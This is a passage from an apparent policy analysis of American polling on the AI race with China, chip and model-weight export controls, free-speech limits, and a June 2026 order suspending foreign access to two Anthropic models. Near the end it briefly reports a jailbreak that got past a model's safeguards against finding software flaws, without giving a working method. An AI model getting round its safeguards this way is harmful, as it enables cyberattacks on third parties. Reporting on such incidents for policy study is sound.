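Only the war-risk text had a statistically clear effect, and only on military spending. Zhang and Dafoe write that it reduced agreement by 27%. This figure matches the relative drop in the average score, from 0.61 in the control group to 0.45, not the share of people who changed their minds. The drop is about a sixth of a point on a scale that spans four points. The share of people who agreed fell by about three percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by six. The averages count everyone who answered "I don't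 know" as having the overall average score, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

Even this effect may not be reliable. The war-risk and common-humanity texts contained the same warning about accidents, but only the one with Musk's quotation changed people's opinions. Zhang and Dafoe also tested three texts on two statements, which made six comparisons. If none of the texts had an effect, there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one comparison would appear significant at the usual 5% threshold.

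The nationalist text, which is closest to what companies and politicians say, did not raise support for military spending. Support was slightly lower than in the control group, though the difference could be due to chance. With about 500 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a tenth of a point.

The control group had also read about an arms race with China, so this result does not show that the race argument fails to persuade people. The experiment tested whether a further appeal adds anything once people have that picture in mind. Many respondents may have had it before the survey. In another part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese research. In the first half, 46% called America's research above average or the best in the world, and in the second half, 53% said the same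 of China's.

### How many Americans want to lead

The belief that China is ahead has, if anything, become more common since 2018. The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026, found that 36% of Americans think China is more advanced in developing AI, 12% think the United States is, and a third aren't sure. When asked how important it was for their country to be "the world's leader" in developing AI, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say extremely or very important (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as those under 30.

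RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives a more enthusiastic account. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Of those surveyed, 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public's answer to whether AI is a must-win competition was "a resounding yes".

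The two surveys' results are closer than they look. RAND's total includes answers of 6 as support, and if Pew's "somewhat important" answers also count as support, Pew's figure is 77%. Most Americans would like their country to lead, but many do not feel strongly about it, and headline writers can emphasize either fact.

Support drops when respondents can reject the idea of a race. American Compass, a conservative think tank, had YouGov interview 1,000 registered voters from May 1 to 5, 2026, for its AI and China Survey. The survey asked how important it was to win the AI race with China and offered the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". A quarter chose it, while 32% called winning very important and 18% called it somewhat important. Those last two figures add up to 50%, although the think tank's summary says 54%. The question also asked about winning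 a race, while Pew's asked about leading, so the extra answer may not explain the whole gap between the two surveys.

American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and 58% of its respondents supported one. The question's wording may have increased that support. Respondents read that selling chips would make American companies leaders in the Chinese market. They then read that a ban would protect America's lead and that China would never let an American company control its market anyway. Only the case for a ban included a rebuttal of the opposing case. The 50% figure is less suspect, because a group that wants to keep chips from China gains little by reporting that half of voters do not call the race important.

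The think tank also asked people who opposed at least some chip sales which argument for restrictions they found most convincing. The most popular was that AI is a dangerous technology, and more so if an authoritarian government such as China's has it. Fewer than one in five chose the argument that the United States is in a race with China. Describing China as authoritarian seems to persuade these people more than describing it as a rival, though some may have chosen the most popular argument because they think AI itself is dangerous.

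RAND's survey also provides some evidence that attitudes to China matter separately from attitudes to AI. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's general view of China. That is plausible, but the survey only shows a correlation, and people can have good reasons to distrust the Chinese government without knowing much about AI.

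### When leading has a price

People who argue that rules will let China take the lead in AI are asking the public to give up some safety for speed. Pollsters have asked Americans about that choice directly, and most of the answers do not favour speed.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might mean ceding America's lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even on those terms. Swartz gives no figure for the majority in the text, so it is hard to compare with other polls.

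In March 2025, Change Research asked 2,299 voters a similar question without singling out China. A majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive globally. Mentioning China therefore did not turn the majority against regulation, although this is only a rough version of the substitution test because the surveys were a year apart and the questions differed in other ways. In the 2025 survey, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, so voters do care about the competition.

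Two polls for the news site Politico found people more divided. In May, respondents chose between safe, well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster, and beating China with fewer safeguards (Politico, *Poll*, 2026). Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety. In September, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk.

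The results may differ partly because Change Research asked about stricter rules, while Politico, in its September poll, asked about slowing down. Someone can want stricter rules while believing they would cause little delay. Companies that oppose regulation say it would cause a long delay. If they are right, the answers about slowing down are more relevant to their argument.

Poll wording can also make caution sound like a way to beat China. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development, surveyed 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents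 who feared China had a good reason to choose it.

Organisations tend to commission poll questions about the policies they want. Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* on a poll that found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others who want AI companies to respect copyright, paid for the poll. The result may well be right, since pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue have found something similar.

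The polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about human control but differed much more about competition, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll shows which goals more people consider important, but not what they would give up to achieve them.

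President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because China might gain an advantage. In the same AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults, including 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast. His argument has evidently not convinced most people that the current pace is right, though more might have objected without it.

### Open models are missing from the experiments

None of these polls asked whether American companies should be free to publish their models' weights or to use Chinese models. The AI Policy Institute came closest in 2024, when 63% of respondents said it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries like China, and 14% disagreed. Taken literally, such a ban would rule out publishing a powerful model's weights, since anyone in China could download them. But many respondents probably pictured a company selling software to a Chinese customer, and might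 have answered differently if the question had mentioned free downloads for American universities.

No published experiment appears to test whether talk of a race with China changes support for open models, or whether calling a model Chinese changes support for restricting it. Recent papers cover related questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China, that tested which kinds of AI rules people prefer by randomly varying the features of proposed rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries about military AI and measured their trust in the United States, China and Russia, but not their views on who should be able to download a model.

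The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could describe a hospital that wants to use a free AI model and ask whether the government should forbid it. They could choose the developer's country at random from China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They could also vary whether the hospital runs the model on its own servers or sends patients' data to the developer, and whether the model passed or failed a security test. If people objected to a Chinese model that ran on the hospital's own servers and had passed the test, but accepted a French one under the same conditions, the country label would be influencing them beyond those facts. If their objections mostly followed the test results and the flow of data, the label would matter less.

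### Voters and officials

Even a good experiment on the public would reveal little about how officials decide. Few voters have a settled view on open weights, so officials have a lot of freedom. They also receive classified briefings, meet lobbyists and have to consider trade talks. Policy can differ widely from what people tell pollsters. Most respondents to the American Compass poll wanted to sell China no AI chips, but the administration had already agreed to license some sales.

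Researchers have studied legislators, though not on this question. In one field experiment, they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, such as one about US-China competition or one about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others received expert information or just a description of the think tank. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the plain description, about as much as expert information did. The 30% covers both kinds of story, so it doesn't isolate the China story's effect. Engagement meant clicking on links or signing up for and attending a webinar, which an aide can do without the legislator changing any position.

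*How new issues become polarized* draws on a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states. That is less than 2% of all state legislators, and those who answer surveys about AI may be unusually interested in it. State legislators also do not control exports or the Entity List.

A better study would put the hospital example, with the same random changes, to congressional staff and to officials at the Commerce Department and the Pentagon. Since few such people are available, each could judge several cases. Even in an anonymous survey, officials might give answers they could defend in public. Once internal records become public, researchers could check the answers against them to see whether officials asked for tests before or after they proposed a restriction, and whether they changed the proposal after getting the results.

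## How far can export controls aimed at China reach?

Export controls are the main legal tool the United States has used to try to slow Chinese AI. They work best on goods that few companies can make and that officials can count. Advanced chips fit that description well, but a model's weights fit it only until the developer publishes them.

### Chip controls since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines, machine parts and design software used to make them. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes these as four chokepoints where the United States and its allies were far ahead. A leading reason for the controls was China's use of AI to modernize its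 armed forces and conduct surveillance. The military reason depends on rivalry with China and the surveillance reason on how China is governed, so the controls relied on both from the start.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links and sold China the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip, the H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and judged chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and the H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has fast memory, so it runs trained models well.

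The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to grant them. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips like Nvidia's H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. It would instead decide case by case, with conditions that included testing in the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. President Trump had announced in December that the government would take a quarter of the revenue from these sales. Faster chips still faced a presumption of refusal.

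China was no less authoritarian and no less of a rival than before. Apart from the money, the administration had moved towards a different theory of how to stay ahead.

### Denial or dependence

Supporters of denying China computing power reason that the best models need enormous amounts of it, that the United States and a few allies control the means of producing it, and that withholding it will slow China's AI development. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Framework*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that a lead might matter because countries with the most advanced models, and enough computing power to use them widely, stand to gain a strategic edge.

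Under the rival theory, the United States gains more by supplying everyone, because foreign customers fund the next generation of American chips, their programmers learn Nvidia's software, and Huawei loses the sales it needs to improve its own chips. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* applies this reasoning to models, arguing that what matters is whether the world will keep building on American technology. A July 2026 Lawfare essay calls it a fallacy that denying access keeps the United States ahead.

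A government can follow both theories at once by refusing chips to China and promoting them elsewhere. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and applications. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) want officials to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

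The theories conflict over whether to sell to China itself, and much depends on how soon AI will matter most. Refusing to sell could help Huawei catch up in ten years, which is a serious concern if decades of ordinary commercial competition lie ahead but a minor one if AI will decide the balance of power within three years. Relying on customers' dependence for power also has a weakness, because a supplier gains leverage only if it might cut customers off, and customers who fear that will look for another supplier.

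### What the AI Diffusion Rule did

The Biden administration tried to combine the two theories in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS announced on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Britain, France, Japan, Taiwan | Almost no limits | Almost no limits | No licence |
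| Middle | Poland, Israel, India, UAE | Approval likely up to a national cap | Refusal likely, unless a company from a favoured country keeps them in a secure facility | No licence |
| Embargoed | China, Russia, Iran | Refusal likely | Refusal likely | No licence |

BIS chose the 18 favoured allies largely because it trusted their governments to stop chips and weights from leaking to countries such as China. The groups did not separate democracies from dictatorships. Poland and the UAE were in the same group, and Gibson Dunn's list of the embargoed group includes Cyprus, a member of the European Union.

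A middle-group country could buy chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one buyer didn't count towards this cap. In practice an H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take 1,700 of them almost five years, which is too long for frontier training. A country that put all 50,000 in one place could finish the same run in two months, so the national cap still allowed frontier training.

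Data-centre operators could get larger allowances if they met strict conditions. They could have no ties to anyone who met BIS's definitions of a military or military-intelligence user, and they had to end their reliance on advanced Chinese AI chips, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Their server rooms could not have windows. American operators also had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, called the tiers an admission that the government could not police every buyer. BIS instead wanted fewer spare chips in circulation, so that fewer could leak.

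The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then extended the licence requirement to the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. It also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies produced with American-controlled chips, which covered almost every large closed model in the world. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) justified the rule by citing the risk that advanced models would help people build chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance.

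### Why the exemption for published weights was awkward

BIS exempted open-weight models from the rule. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, quotes BIS's reason that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh the risks". The law firm Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) also describes the exemption as the government's present assessment, which it could revise.

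The exemption makes little sense if the aim is to keep model weights from China. If OpenAI had wanted to give a Polish bank a copy of a large closed model to run itself, BIS would probably have refused a licence for fear that the weights would reach China. But OpenAI could have posted the same weights online without a licence, and the Chinese army could have downloaded them immediately. Publication would also have increased the dangers that BIS cited, such as help with biological weapons, because anyone could have removed the safeguards.

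BIS also left closed models uncontrolled if they were no more capable than the best published one. That was sensible, since restricting a model gains nothing when an equally capable one is freely available. But BIS did not require the published model to be American, so if the rule had stayed in force, a Chinese company could have ended American control over a closed American model by publishing a better one. Controls on a particular model might have lasted only 4 to 7 months, based on the British AISI's estimate of the gap in cyber ability.

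The exemption is easier to defend under the dependence theory, because published American weights encourage other countries to build on American AI. It also had little downside in January 2025, when American companies were keeping their strongest models closed anyway.

The rule never took effect in practice. BIS had given companies until May 15, 2025 to comply, but announced two days earlier that it would withdraw the rule. The Trump administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

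### Published information and free speech

Published weights would have been hard to control even without a special exemption. BIS's regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, whether from a library, a conference or a website. This exclusion protects scientists, who could hardly publish if every foreign reader needed a licence, and it reflects the fact that officials cannot keep public information from one country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that the control did not cover published open-weight models.

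BIS wrote this exclusion and can make exceptions to it. Since 2020 it has controlled certain computer files for 3D-printing guns even when someone posts them online. A computer can use a file of weights directly, as it can a gun file but not a physics paper. An exception for weights would therefore have a precedent, but its defenders would still have to address the First Amendment's limits on the government's power to restrict speech.

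American courts have generally treated source code, the human-readable form of a program, as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. It held that requiring him to get a licence first was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction imposed before anyone speaks. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court recognized source code as speech in 2000. In 2001 a third agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did.

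Weights are a harder case because nobody reads them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A writer for Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are made from human expression and produce more of it, so they have a claim to count as "pure speech", which the government can restrict only for the strongest reasons.

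Rozenshtein's view seems closer to the existing cases, since the Bernstein ruling relied on the fact that people read source code. But researchers also study weights, and publishing them lets others check scientific claims. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and recommends designing any licensing system as if the First Amendment applied. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly and to go to court promptly if they wanted to ban a film. A licensing system that let BIS leave an application for open weights unanswered for a year would probably fail that standard.

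Restrictions on Chinese weights raise a further First Amendment question, because the amendment also protects people who receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The publications at issue included the Peking Review, a magazine from Beijing. If weights are speech, that precedent would be an obstacle to a ban on downloading Kimi. The government could cite the Court's 2025 decision upholding a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. But the Court based that decision on TikTok's collection of Americans' data, and a self-hosted model sends no data to its developer.

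### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a weapon of war. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys but gave foreigners only 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using idle computers. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing encryption source code, but not the same code on a floppy disk. Later, supporters of the email encryption program PGP printed its source code as books, exported them lawfully and scanned the code into computers in Europe.

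The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption by then, online shops needed it, and the courts had begun to side with programmers. In 2015 researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the weak "export-grade" keys created to comply with the controls, which let attackers break into connections that should have been secure.

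Opponents of controls on AI models now cite the history of American export controls on encryption. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security company Corgea, argues that such rules bind only the people who least need to be stopped. The comparison is strongest where foreign products are as good as American ones. Customers who could not buy American encryption in the 1990s could buy a foreign product instead, and developers who cannot get American open weights today can download Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi.

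Encryption is a poor comparison in other ways. It mainly protects its users, while a capable model can also be used to attack other people's computers. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published description, but nobody can rebuild a frontier model that way without thousands of chips. Withholding frontier weights therefore denies a rival more than withholding encryption did. Printing the weights in books to get around export controls would also be impractical, since even the compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill roughly 900 million pages.

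The most important difference between encryption and large AI models is the hardware they need. Encryption software ran on any home computer, so once it was out, the government had nothing else to control. Large AI models still need expensive chips that few companies can make.

### What officials can still control

Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest are chips and the machines that make them.

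In practice, export controls can reach weights that a developer has not yet published. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreigners access to two models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* says that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights now that BIS has withdrawn the Diffusion Rule, but for closed models that goes too far, at least as a description of what the government can do in practice. It is uncertain whether using a model on its developer's servers legally counts as an export. If the power to require such a licence is valid, it covers services as well as files.

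Officials can also pressure companies that host or run models. Hugging Face and the large American cloud companies must obey American orders, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. But a Chinese user can get the same weights from a site in China. An essay in Just Security warns that licensing open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would end open access and still do little about misuse inside the United States.

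Rented computing power is a larger gap in the controls. Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in data centres abroad without importing them. The Diffusion Rule would have made many foreign operators agree not to train the largest closed models for Chinese customers. On the day it announced the rule's withdrawal, BIS warned that such services could still need a licence if they supported Chinese military uses, but this covers far less than the rule would have.

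### Have the chip controls worked?

Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from building strong models. Just Security's essay on technological power concludes that the controls can delay China but no longer determine who leads in AI. It cites downloads and derivatives of Chinese models, which are better evidence of the models' popularity than of the controls' effect on Chinese research. Measuring the delay would require knowing how good Chinese models would be if Nvidia had been free to sell its best chips in China.

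Chinese models still trail American ones, which could mean either that the controls work or that Chinese companies have less money. Distillation makes the controls' effect harder to see, because a company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers may hide some of the effect of having fewer chips.

Critics say the controls backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient, and DeepSeek is their main example. DeepSeek reports training V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s for about $5.6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier experiments or staff. The run used about a thirtieth of the computing power at which BIS planned to start controlling model weights. The controls clearly did shape the engineers' work in one respect. They programmed the chips at an unusually low level to make better use of the slow data links that Nvidia had introduced to satisfy the 2022 rule.

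But V3 also saved computing power by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Google and Mistral, which faced no chip ban, had already built models this way. The H800 was a powerful Nvidia chip that China could buy legally until October 2023, so V3 is partly evidence of a gap in the first rule and weaker evidence of what Chinese companies can do without American chips.

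Efficiency also makes each chip more useful, but developers still need more chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, met persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia chips for training. Jamestown reports that it takes four Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip, and that Chinese factories still cannot make enough. It also says that chipmakers in China can tune their products to Chinese models once the weights are public, which American chip controls cannot prevent.

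The evidence suggests that chip shortages have held Chinese developers back by an unknown amount. It gives less support to the original military reason for the controls. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but the Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, and a compressed model of that size runs on a single good graphics card. The controls may keep the Chinese military from having the best AI, but they do little to stop it from using models that anyone can download.

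## Are the same arguments applied to allied countries?

American officials have left French and Emirati open-weight models alone, although several of their arguments about Chinese models would also apply to those models. Yet in June 2026 they cut every ally off from two American closed models because they feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Several allied governments restricted DeepSeek in 2025, and many Europeans now worry about American suppliers for much the same reasons that Americans worry about Chinese ones.

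### Why a government might trust its allies more

A government can treat an ally differently from a rival without being inconsistent, because the danger from a foreign supplier depends partly on how likely the supplier's government is to exploit it. France has a defence treaty with the United States, and it would gain little from sabotaging American hospitals and would risk a great deal if it were caught. If the French AI company Mistral did something wrong, Americans could also expect more help from French courts and officials than they would get from Chinese ones against a Chinese company.

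CSIS (2025) points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key steps in making AI chips, so American export controls on China can't succeed unless these allies impose their own. If Washington treated Dutch companies as suspects, the Dutch might be less willing to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

These are good reasons when the worry is a hostile government, but they don't apply when it is a criminal who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. Allies also spy on each other. Pierre Marion, who ran France's foreign intelligence service in the early 1980s, later acknowledged that he had set up a unit to collect the secrets of American companies, including IBM.

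### France's Mistral

Some of the arguments made against Chinese models could also be made against the French company Mistral. The French state's investment bank, Bpifrance, owns part of it. French law lets the prime minister authorise surveillance of foreigners' communications without a judge's approval. An American business that builds on Mistral's models depends on a foreign supplier for the next version.

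Mistral, like Alibaba, cannot recall a model's weights once it has released them. The company published its first model in September 2023 by posting a download link, and within days the news site 404 Media reported that the model would give detailed instructions for murder. In May 2025 the American security firm Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's Pixtral models were 18 to 40 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to give dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear information. Enkrypt sells protection against such failures. It also compared open-weight models with closed ones, a weakness that may also affect the claim that DeepSeek's agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. The DeepSeek claim was widely repeated in the American debate, while Enkrypt's report drew no visible response from Washington.

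No American state or federal agency appears to have barred Mistral's models on security grounds. The Trump administration did threaten the company in December 2025, but over trade. The US Trade Representative named Mistral and Spotify among the European firms that might face fees or restrictions if the EU kept penalising American technology companies.

Mistral's size probably explains part of the difference. Far fewer developers build on its models than on Qwen, so officials with limited time would reasonably look at Qwen first. They also have reason to worry less about deliberate sabotage by a French developer, which has less motive for it, but neither point justifies ignoring weak safeguards.

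### Authoritarian partners in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is authoritarian but not a rival of the United States. Its government funds the Falcon models, and G42, the country's leading AI company, has even closer ties to the government. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

The UAE also has a record of spying through technology. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence operatives had helped it hack the phones of dissidents and journalists, and that its targets included Americans. Later that year the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that the Emirati messaging app ToTok was a government spying tool. The app's makers denied this.

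The United States still pursued AI deals in the Gulf. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

American officials had worried about G42 mainly because of its ties to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company's links to Chinese military firms. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, although the UAE remained as authoritarian as before.

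Some of these deals are still described in the language of democracy. OpenAI describes the data centres in its international project as built on "democratic AI rails", and some of them are in the UAE, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given more weight to whether a country is a democracy, and has argued against building large AI data centres in the Gulf. But in July 2025 WIRED reported a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek Gulf investment, and that this would probably enrich dictators. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in the company that September.

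The most reasonable defence of American policy is that the UAE is too small to overtake the United States and might turn to Huawei if refused chips. This defence is about rivalry and does not address how the Emirati government could use the better computers it now has against dissidents.

Country labels are also hard to apply to the Gulf's models. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi published K2 Think, which they built on a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A rule against Chinese models would have to specify whether it covered K2 Think.

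### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in that time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans.

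Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. The immediate cause was a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards meant to stop people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says that Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had reportedly told officials about the jailbreak.

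Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. The administration blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks said Amodei had refused to act, according to Fortune (2026), and an unnamed official complained to Fox Business of the company's "recklessness".

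Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick for his evidence. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said the likely legal basis was a rule on military-intelligence users. The rule lists China, Russia and several other countries, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. It also lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports to other countries if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach a listed country's intelligence services. That would explain how a fear of Chinese and Russian spies led to a ban that applied to British hospitals. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had often sent private letters restricting chip exports to particular customers in China, but calls an order this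 broad unprecedented.

The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. The Next Web reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. An administration official said exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to the New York Post story *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026).

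The official had a point, because each additional group of users gives a spy another identity to assume. But a Chinese agent can also open an account under a false American name. The order also did not reflect the reasons for trusting allies more than rivals. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had put Britain in its most trusted group because the administration expected the British government to stop leaks, and Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's release.

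The members of Congress also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. If they did, the order kept little from China. The Next Web reports that more than 80 cybersecurity leaders made this argument in an open letter, which said Anthropic's models were only slightly ahead of rivals such as Moonshot's freely available Kimi 2.7. That may be true for the minor flaws in the demonstration, but it is doubtful for the models in general, because the joint British and American tests in July found the best closed models well ahead of even the newer Kimi K3 at attacking networks.

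On June 26 the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all of them American. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned to the general public the next day. Mythos 5 had never been open to the public and remained limited to selected organisations. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reports. The company also promised to let federal authorities examine frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

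Allied leaders had reacted with alarm. President Macron said France would not buy such models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026).

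Access remained uneven after the June order ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first letting AISI test it, although it had given access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left AISI out. Since the order was no longer in force, this was apparently Anthropic's decision, and the company has not publicly explained it. Also in September, the EU's cybersecurity agency finally began testing the older Mythos 5.

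### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

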